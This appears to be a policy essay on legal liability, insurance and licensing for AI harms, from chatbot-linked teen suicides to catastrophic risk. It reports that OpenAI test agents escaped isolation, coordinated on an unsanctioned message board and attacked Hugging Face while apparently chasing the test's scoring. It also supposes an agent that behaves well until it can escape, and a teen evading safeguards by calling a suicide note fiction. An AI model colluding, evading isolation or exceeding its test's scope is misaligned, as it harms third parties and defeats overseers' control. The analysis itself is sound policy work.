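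A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of the danger, and Judge Conway let that claim proceed. Goldman asks whether a mother who did not use the app would have seen a warning on it. This is a fair objection to relying on an on-screen warning, but it is weaker if the warning is emailed to parents.

California chose a list of specific duties. SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide, including referring users at risk to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child of this at least every three hours and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for the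 child or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. A family can prove a missing reminder far more easily than an unreasonable design. The weakness is the knowledge requirement, because a company that avoids finding out its users' ages will have fewer duties.

### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Product liability developed around physical goods, and Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Judge Conway treated the app as a product when a claim concerns faults in its design, but not when the claim concerns the ideas its characters express. Under this distinction, a product liability claim could rest on the app's failure to check ages or to offer a way to report bad conversations, but not on a chatbot's gloomy view of life.

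Goldman thinks the distinction makes no sense, because nobody can describe what is wrong with the app without describing what its characters say. He has a point about features such as a humanlike manner, which consists largely of words. It's harder to see how a missing alarm for self-harm expresses anything. California judges may not follow Conway anyway. In earlier litigation over social media, a California state court held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. The Raines could likewise lose on the product question and still proceed with a negligence claim.

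A statute can settle the matter by defining AI systems as products. The AI LEAD Act does this, as does the EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers software, including AI. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, so European courts will have to draw a line much like Conway's.

The constitutional argument is more serious because Congress cannot override it by statute. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits in which plaintiffs blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Judge Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". In her view, the defendants had compared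 chatbots with video games and social media without explaining which similarities mattered.

*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the ruling unfortunate, and Goldman wrote that words strung together are speech by definition. These critics are probably right that courts will eventually protect much of what chatbots write, since people read it for information and ideas. That would not defeat every claim, because a court could protect a chatbot's opinions about death and still let a family sue over a company's failure to act on a child's stated plan to die. Legislators who want their law to survive should therefore regulate features and procedures rather than ban topics.

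### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue that person but not Facebook. This protection covers information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Whether it covers a chatbot company depends on whether the company is at least partly responsible for the chatbot's replies.

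Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that it is not, because the output depends entirely on what the user asks for. GZERO Media reports that she conceded this would be hard to prove in court. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, reports law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, and that this has never excused people from liability for defamation. Volokh's argument is stronger, because a child may type one line and receive a paragraph that no one has written before.

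Courts have so far dealt mostly with AI features on social networks, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). One federal judge in California held in 2024 that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate users' posts. The same court has indicated that AI tools that improve or rewrite advertisements may fall outside that immunity, depending on how much they contribute. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court denied immunity for an algorithm's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a minor. Another appeals court had protected Facebook's recommendations in 2019. The law firm expects the question of generative AI to reach the courts soon.

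Treating a reply as the company's own expression strengthens its First Amendment defense but weakens its claim to immunity for other people's content. In a later alert, Crowell & Moring warned that features producing new content might lose both protections.

A state legislature cannot narrow a federal immunity, so if higher courts extended Section 230 to chatbots, families might be unable to collect damages under SB 243. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to Section 230 that excludes content a company's own AI system generates. The AI LEAD Act attempts something similar by classifying AI systems as products, which would rule out the immunity argument, according to the National Law Review.

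### Causation and access to evidence

OpenAI's main defense against the Raines is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's statements that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Neither point is conclusive. A chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and cause harm in the next, and a vulnerable child may be the person a careless design harms most. Still, suicide usually has several causes, and a family has to convince a jury that the chatbot was a substantial one.

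The company holds most of the useful evidence, including safety tests and staff warnings. An American claimant can demand such documents through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, but discovery is expensive and usually starts only after the claimant sues. The AI LEAD Act would help claimants by letting a jury infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when the harm is of a kind that such defects ordinarily cause.

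The EU directive goes further. It applies to products that enter the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Suppose a family sues the invented chatbot company in Germany:

1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, such as conversations saved on the child's phone.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
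3. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The family has to bring some evidence before the burden of proof shifts to the company, so the rule is less harsh on companies than a general reversal of the burden would be.

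The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have created similar rules for claims based on fault, including court orders to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the product directive must now rely on ordinary national negligence laws, which differ between countries.

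### Damage and waivers

Product liability may not cover the harm to a child who becomes dependent on a chatbot, drops out of sports and stops sleeping. Mondaq describes a recent case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York product liability law requires physical injury. The EU directive covers medically recognized psychological harm. SB 243 lets an injured person claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees. Fixed sums like this are worth copying when the injury is hard to value in money, since few lawyers would otherwise take the case.

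Companies may try to avoid liability through their terms of use. The AI LEAD Act would void terms that waive a user's rights, limit where the user can sue or unreasonably restrict the developer's liability. The EU directive forbids contracts that exclude or limit liability to an injured person. Any statute to protect children needs such a clause, because a 14-year-old will accept almost any terms to use a chatbot. The AI LEAD Act would also bar developers from treating a risk as open and obvious to a user under 18.

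### Comparing the statutory routes

The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, relies mainly on prevention. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), companies would have to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children, pay for independent safety audits every year and alert parents when a child is in imminent danger. The bill would also ban chatbots from mimicking emotion in ways that isolate children or make them dependent.

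| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a family would have to prove | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, not law | Defective design, missing warning, broken promise about the product, or grounds for strict liability | Individuals, groups of claimants, state and federal attorneys general |
| California SB 243 | In force | Violation of a listed duty, and an injury from it | Injured person |
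| SAFE KIDS Act | Senate bill, not law | Nothing; the bill works through assessments, audits and bans | No right for families in the sponsor's summary |
| Duty of care for minors | Advocates' proposal | Unreasonable precautions, and harm from them | Courts would hear claims; details left to Congress |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from December 9 | Defect, damage and a causal link, with help from presumptions | Injured person or heirs |

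SB 243 gives the clearest instructions but could soon be out of date, since it is designed around the chatbots of 2025. A general duty of care would also cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, but it would create some uncertainty. A good statute could combine the two by listing minimum precautions and imposing a general duty on top. Following the list would be evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. The SAFE KIDS audits would fit well with this approach, because an auditor's ignored warning is strong evidence of a breach.

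### Deepfake victims and voters

The same rules work less well for a girl whose classmate has used a nudify app on her photograph. She may not know who did it. Even if she finds out, he may be 15 and have no money. The app's owner may be anonymous or in another country. The social network where the picture circulates can invoke Section 230, because someone else supplied the picture. Product liability offers little, since her injury is humiliation and fear. A liability rule written for her would need to recognize emotional and reputational harm, set a fixed minimum award and let a court order platforms to identify an anonymous defendant, though any money would still arrive long after the picture had spread.

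The developer of the open image model behind the app is easier to find. Weil thinks a court would plausibly hold the developer of an open model liable even after someone else modified it. But a developer has a good defense on both breach and causation if it removed sexual images from its training data and a stranger later added them back.

Election disinformation is worse suited to private lawsuits. A candidate can sue for defamation over a fake speech, though probably not before the vote. A voter who believed the speech has lost nothing a court could value. Weil, who favors liability for most AI problems, accepts that nobody could bring a tort suit over election interference or misinformation in general. A legislature could let an attorney general sue instead. Discrimination already has its own body of law, and the EU directive excludes it as a ground for compensation.

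### Industry's objections

Developers object to paying for what users do deliberately. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Miers as saying that it is hard to hold a company liable if it had reasonable safeguards and the user set out to defeat them. This seems right when the user is an adult running a scam, and it is mostly consistent with negligence law. The argument is less persuasive when the user is a teenager who tells a chatbot that the suicide note is for a short story. Any company with young users can predict that trick, so a reasonable safeguard has to account for it.

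Another complaint is that product law judges whether something was defective when the maker sold it, whereas an AI system may change every week. The EU directive addresses this by keeping manufacturers responsible for defects that arise later from updates or machine learning under their control. The retroactive clause in the AI LEAD Act is harder to defend. It would apply the new rules to any suit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm, which the National Law Review says could raise due process concerns. Dropping the clause would barely weaken the bill, because a company cannot redesign last year's chatbot, so the clause would compensate past victims without deterring anyone.

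The broadest objection is that lawsuits will drive useful products off the market. Goldman suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could extinguish the AI industry. Weil replies that liability slows a company down only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. His reply assumes that companies collect most of the benefit they create. A chatbot that talks a lonely man out of suicide may earn its maker nothing extra, while one that talks him into it could cost its maker millions. Under strict liability, a cautious company might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone. This is a good reason to prefer a negligence or defect standard for general-purpose chatbots, so that a company that takes sensible precautions can let its chatbot keep talking to people in distress. The case for strict liability is stronger for romantic companions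 marketed to children, because society would lose much less if those products disappeared.

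## Writing liability rules for losses no company could pay

A company is judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award, and it has less reason to be careful than one that would have to pay in full. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that victims also lose, because nobody makes up the shortfall. He thinks no AI company could cover the worst catastrophes alone, and for scale he cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

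### A $30 million safeguard

An invented AI developer is worth $2 billion. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone uses its model to cause a disaster costing $100 billion. For $30 million a year, the company could add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.05%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by

(0.001 − 0.0005) × $100 billion = $50 million a year,

so it is worth buying, and a court using Learned Hand's test would call the company negligent for leaving it out. But the shareholders can lose only $2 billion. Under strict liability the safeguard saves them 0.0005 × $2 billion, or $1 million a year. Under negligence it would free them from liability altogether, and even that is worth only $2 million. Either way the company does better to take the risk.

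Suppose a chatbot company, also worth $2 billion, expects ten claims a year for injuries to children, at $10 million each. A $30 million safeguard would prevent five of them. That again avoids $50 million in expected losses, but this company would have had to pay all of those losses itself, so it buys the safeguard.

| Company's worth | What could go wrong | Expected loss prevented per year | Company's own saving | Buys the safeguard? |
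|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | One $100 billion disaster | $50 million | $1 million | No |
| $60 billion | One $100 billion disaster | $50 million | $30 million | Breaks even |
| $400 billion | One $100 billion disaster | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | Ten $10 million claims a year | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |

How well liability deters a developer depends on the developer's size as well as the size of the disaster. Some frontier developers are worth far more than $60 billion, and ordinary liability might deter them well enough from risking a $100 billion disaster, but it would not deter them enough from risking a pandemic. Halving a 0.1% chance of a $16 trillion loss is worth $8 billion a year to society, but only $200 million to a company worth $400 billion.

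### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can also be judgment-proof against small claims if it runs out of money before victims can collect. Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023.

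Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI blamed its legal costs for the bankruptcy but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites the chief executive's declaration that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. The case is therefore poor evidence for Goldman's fear that plaintiffs' lawyers could extinguish the AI industry.

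The company held an auction on December 1. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a new firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, as the winning bidder for the app, at just over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay another $20 million for a permanent, nonexclusive license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives the cash part of the larger bid as $24.7 million. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two deals would raise about $45 million in cash. The court will consider both on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to close them around December 31. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August, and at that rate it would lose more than $20 million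 between filing for bankruptcy and closing the deals.

Families with claims will probably have to collect from that money. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", so the buyer would normally owe nothing for what the app did before the sale. People with injury claims are usually unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the lawyers who run the bankruptcy. If $30 million remained for unsecured creditors, and they were owed $50 million in ordinary debts and $25 million for injuries, each would receive 40 cents on the dollar. A family with a $5 million claim would get $2 million.

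The real figure could be higher or lower. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits. The families who settled in January had also sued Google, which can pay, while anyone who sues Character Technologies alone is in a much weaker position.

The sale also pits some children's privacy against compensation for others. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of users' conversations. They count 2.1 million minors among more than 21 million American accounts. The company now promises not to transfer accounts of users under 18. Withholding those accounts is surely right, but every asset kept out of the sale could leave less money for the children its chatbots harmed.

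The bankruptcy is better evidence about compensation than about deterrence, because Character Technologies had a great deal to lose when it launched its app. But a start-up that spends twice what it earns may be worth very little by the time a case reaches trial, and its founders know this when they decide how much to spend on safety.

### Punishing near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also proposes that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse. The company would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, while it can still afford to.

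Suppose the $2 billion developer's model also has a 10% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident through the weakness that could lead to the disaster. The safeguard would halve this chance too. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The part of the disaster that no court could collect is $100 billion minus $2 billion, or $98 billion.
2. At a 0.1% chance, its expected cost is $98 million a year.
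3. Since the smaller accident happens once every ten years on average, a court should add $980 million to the damages each time.
4. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of that award from 10% to 5%, which saves the company $49 million a year.

The company would now buy the safeguard. But this works only if near misses are fairly common. If the smaller accident had only a 2% chance, the award would have to be $4.9 billion, which the company could not pay either. Some catastrophes may have no near misses. For example, if an AI agent behaved well until it could escape, courts would have no earlier accident to punish.

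American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Legislators could remove that limit by statute, but the Constitution also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy due process. With ordinary damages of $50 million, an award at that ratio would be $450 million. The safeguard would then save the company $26 million a year, counting ordinary compensation and its own stake in the disaster, and the company would again leave it out.

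A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put it above 50%. Awards based on these two estimates would differ tenfold. A regulator could publish a standard estimate for courts to use, which would be crude but better than leaving each jury to guess.

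Weil's rule would greatly benefit victims of near misses but do little for most people who suffer the harms on the near-term agenda. A chatbot that encourages a child's suicide causes terrible harm, but there is usually no evidence in such a case that the model could help with a pathogen, so a court would have no catastrophic risk to include in the damages.

### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

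Insurance can replace an award that the company could never pay with a premium that it has to pay every year. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, borrows the idea from nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. The liability would have four features:

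- Claimants would not have to prove carelessness.
- Only the developer would be liable, even if a deployer contributed.
- The law would cap the total.
- The developer would have to carry insurance.

Trout argues that a legal cap backed by insurance leaves victims better off, though it may seem to favor industry, because it is higher than the cap bankruptcy already puts on what a company pays. He also argues that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover. Making only one company liable keeps premiums down because insurers don't have to cover the same accident several times.

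For the $2 billion developer, the amount of cover determines whether the plan works. With $100 billion of cover, a premium equal to the expected claims would be $100 million a year. A $30 million safeguard would cut that to $50 million, so the company would buy the safeguard. With $20 billion, the safeguard would save only $10 million. Cover must reach $60 billion for the safeguard to pay for itself. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make companies more careful.

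Nuclear accident cover is much smaller than these amounts. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, a reactor site carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. With $16 billion of cover, the AI developer would save $8 million a year. Trout would leave larger risks to government reinsurance or indemnities, which could weaken the incentive again unless the government charged according to risk.

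Insurance may also correct a company's optimism. The developers who move fastest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, which Trout calls a form of the winner's curse. If the $400 billion developer thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would value the safeguard at $5 million a year and decline it, even though it could pay for the whole disaster. An insurer with a more accurate estimate would charge it enough to make the safeguard worth buying.

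Insurers can also demand specific precautions. Critics say they often don't, because safety research helps their competitors and strict demands drive customers away. Trout expects this to be less of a problem for catastrophes, where insurers would have to pool their money and customers couldn't switch to another insurer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor accidents, sends engineers to inspect plants. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body through which the industry regulates itself, once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility had ignored safety warnings, and the utility's chief executive lost his job.

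Inspectors may not be able to judge an AI model as well as engineers can judge a reactor. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, while developers update models constantly and anyone can modify an open model after release. An insurer that cannot tell whether the $30 million safeguard works has no basis for lowering the premium. This is probably the main weakness in Trout's plan, and better methods for testing models would help more than a higher cap.

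Insurers have so far been wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. Specialist insurers, by contrast, have begun to offer AI cover. Armilla, for example, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses that businesses suffer when their chatbots make mistakes.

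Developers themselves appear to have little cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. With $300 million of cover, the safeguard would save an insured developer $150,000 a year in premiums. If a legislature required $60 billion of cover now, developers would probably find nobody willing to sell it, so the requirement would act as a ban unless the government provided part of the cover.

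Compulsory insurance could do more for near-term victims than for victims of catastrophe. Almost every American state makes drivers carry insurance because many could not otherwise pay for the injuries they cause. The law could likewise require a companion-chatbot company to carry, say, $100 million of cover before it accepts users under 18. If Character Technologies had held such a policy, the families could have claimed from a solvent insurer. Insurers already sell cover for claims of this size, and they would have good reason to ask how the company checks users' ages.

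### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible company cannot. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay a failed insurer's claims. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is.

If the $2 billion developer causes the $100 billion disaster, its competitors owe the other $98 billion. The developer still loses no more than $2 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $1 million a year to it. The remaining $49 million of the yearly saving goes to its competitors. If there are five of them with equal shares, each would gain almost $10 million a year from the safeguard. None would pay $30 million for it alone, but they would all gain if they split the cost or made the developer buy it as a condition of joint insurance.

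The plan therefore relies on competitors to monitor each other. Friedman expects them to share alignment tools, agree on outside audits and insure each other, as many large law firms do. He suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove doubts about whether such agreements are legal. Competitors know the technology better than a regulator does and can act faster. But they also have reasons to use safety standards to keep new companies out, and the exemption would make that easier.

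Friedman suggests dividing the bill according to riskiness, estimated from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. None of these would change if a developer added the $30 million safeguard, so a careful company would owe as much as a careless one of the same size. A formula based on test results or audits would reward precautions directly.

Sharing the bill among competitors could make the responsible company more reckless, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman's simplest answer is that competitors should pay nothing until the company has exhausted its own money. But he worries that this could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or push its staff and technology toward a less scrupulous buyer, so he considers having competitors pay sooner, perhaps through loans that the company must repay. The stricter rule seems better, because any failing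 developer could claim to be close to a breakthrough.

A harder problem is that a catastrophe caused by AI would probably reduce the value of every AI company just when the survivors had to raise $98 billion, so they might be unable to pay. Friedman also accepts that his plan would have no effect unless the underlying law makes the responsible company liable.

His plan covers only catastrophes, but its model suits small claims well. A fund financed by all companion-chatbot companies could pay any court award that a bankrupt member left unpaid. The sums would be modest, and one company's failure would not usually cause the others to fail.

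### Reaching founders and parent companies

Corporate law protects a company's owners from its debts, so a wealthy parent company can place a risky business in a small subsidiary and lose only what it put in. Courts can ignore the separation when owners have abused it, but they rarely do. A statute could make the parent liable automatically.

Parent liability would be very effective if the parent is rich enough, but it adds nothing if the developer has no parent. If a company worth $400 billion owns the $2 billion developer, parent liability raises the value of the safeguard from $1 million to the full $50 million a year.

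Companies could also avoid the rule by backing a developer without owning it. Google did not own Character Technologies, so Garcia had to allege that Google had helped to build the product. A parent-company rule should therefore cover businesses that supply most of a developer's money, staff or computing power, even if they don't own it. Drafters would need to exclude ordinary investors and cloud providers, which could otherwise become liable for companies they don't control.

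Personal liability gives executives less incentive to prevent a catastrophe. The safeguard would save an executive with $100 million an average of $50,000 a year. Even a very rich founder could pay only a small part of a $100 billion loss, and most executives would ask for insurance or an indemnity.

Personal liability matters more for injured children, because founders may keep their wealth when their company fails. The Kentucky Attorney General has sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. A founder who personally approved a dangerous design has a weak claim to protection from lawsuits by the people it harmed. Extending personal liability to every engineer or director would mostly discourage careful people from taking those jobs.

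### SB 1047, the CLAIM Act and California's suit against OpenAI

California nearly enacted a liability law for catastrophes in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could sue after a death, an injury or property damage, or when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for a later one.

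The clause on imminent threats would have let the state punish some near misses. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, compared with the $980 million that Weil's method would require in the example. The bill would also have required courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability.

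Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, relies on disclosure instead, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The case for a liability law became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

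Hugging Face was a bystander to this test, and two draft congressional bills would help victims in its position. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act has a clause on unintended actions against third parties. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes Trahan's draft more broadly, as a way for people harmed by AI to seek damages from developers.

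Making it easier to sue does not increase the amount a defendant can pay. If the CLAIM Act doubled a victim's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, the safeguard's value to the $2 billion developer would rise from $500,000 to $1 million a year. The draft could still help many people with smaller losses, such as a shop owner whose accounts were emptied by an AI agent. A child who talks to a companion chatbot is a user rather than a third party, so the final text should state whether users can rely on it too.

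California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot", which is close to Weil's idea of a near miss. OpenAI can afford a much larger award than the hypothetical developer could. But if the court considers only the damage to Hugging Face, the award may be too small to reflect what similar agents could do to a hospital or a power grid.

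The case also arose during a test of agents that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, a stage of development that product liability handles badly. A statute could close this gap by starting the developer's duty of care when it first runs a model, instead of when it puts a product on the market.

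## Deciding whether to require a license

Liability gives a developer worth $2 billion almost no reason to spend $30 million on a safeguard against a disaster whose damages it could never pay. The main attraction of licensing is that a regulator could refuse to let the company release its model without the safeguard, whatever the company's size. But the regulator has to be able to tell whether the safeguard works, which insurers also find difficult.

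Some large AI companies once called for licensing. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an agency to license the development of large models and set tests they must pass before release. He made that case to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Microsoft also wanted licenses for operators of the most powerful models. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option.

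### What needs approval

A licensing law can require approval at four points, and an examiner can check different things at each.

| What needs approval | What an examiner can check | What the license can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staff, finances, past incidents | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
| A training run | Plans, computing power, protection of the model's weights | Abilities that nobody predicted |
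| Release of a model | The finished model's abilities and safeguards | Harm during internal use, and changes made after release |
| A particular use | Performance in that job, with the people it affects | Theft, loss of control and unapproved uses |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a license required only at release would have come too late. Licensing the training run would have been early enough, but the examiner would have had no model to test. A drafter worried about loss of control should therefore require approval before a company lets a new model act on its own, even internally.

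Suppose the invented frontier developer wants to release the model it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. An application might proceed like this:

1. The developer submits its own test results, a description of its safeguards, its plan for protecting the weights and a record of incidents during internal use.
2. An outside tester gets access to the model with the safeguards switched off, to find out what it can do, and then with them on, to find out how easily a user can defeat them.
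3. The regulator compares the results with a published standard. For example, the standard might say that the model must not raise a novice's success rate at a set of laboratory tasks by more than a fixed amount.
4. The regulator approves the release, refuses it or attaches conditions, such as limiting some abilities to vetted customers.
5. The developer reports incidents and applies again before any update that changes the model's abilities substantially.

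The regulator also needs a way to suspend the license. If new evidence of danger appears, the regulator could order the developer to withdraw the model at once and then hold a hearing within days. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, though a hospital that relies on the model would need time to move to an older version. Suspension achieves very little once the developer has published the weights.

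### The MONITOR Act and competing bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing system for advanced models. A developer would need approval before releasing such a model, independent verification organizations would test it, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

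Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but does not make every developer wait for approval. The July version, as summarized by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), required the Commerce Department to license the verifiers and imposed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

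Senators Hawley and Blumenthal preferred government testers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy program before selling them. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

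| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill, not law | Independent verifiers | Developer needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, not law | Independent verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, not law | Department of Energy | Developer must take part in testing |
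| Executive Order 14409 | In force | Federal agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Developer may offer early access |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | No approval required |

Government testers can use classified information about weapons and don't depend on developers for business. Private verifiers can hire faster and pay staff more. But a verifier that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. A drafter who wants private testing should let the regulator assign the verifier and collect the fee.

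The MONITOR Act's license is for advanced models, so of the four invented companies it would probably cover only the frontier developer.

### Federal review without a licensing law

The United States already has something close to a licensing requirement for frontier models, though Congress has not enacted one. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this to models that find security flaws with unusual speed and precision. Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public over safety concerns.

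President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires federal agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in the section containing these provisions authorizes a mandatory license.

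Ten days later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved partners. One AI executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime". OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such reviews permanent, according to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm.

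The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after its limited launch. In early August it reportedly finished the framework but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found in mid-October that the framework was still secret and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two pieces are not independent. The sequence of events still supports his main point, because a company that risks losing its market by declining a review will treat the review as compulsory.

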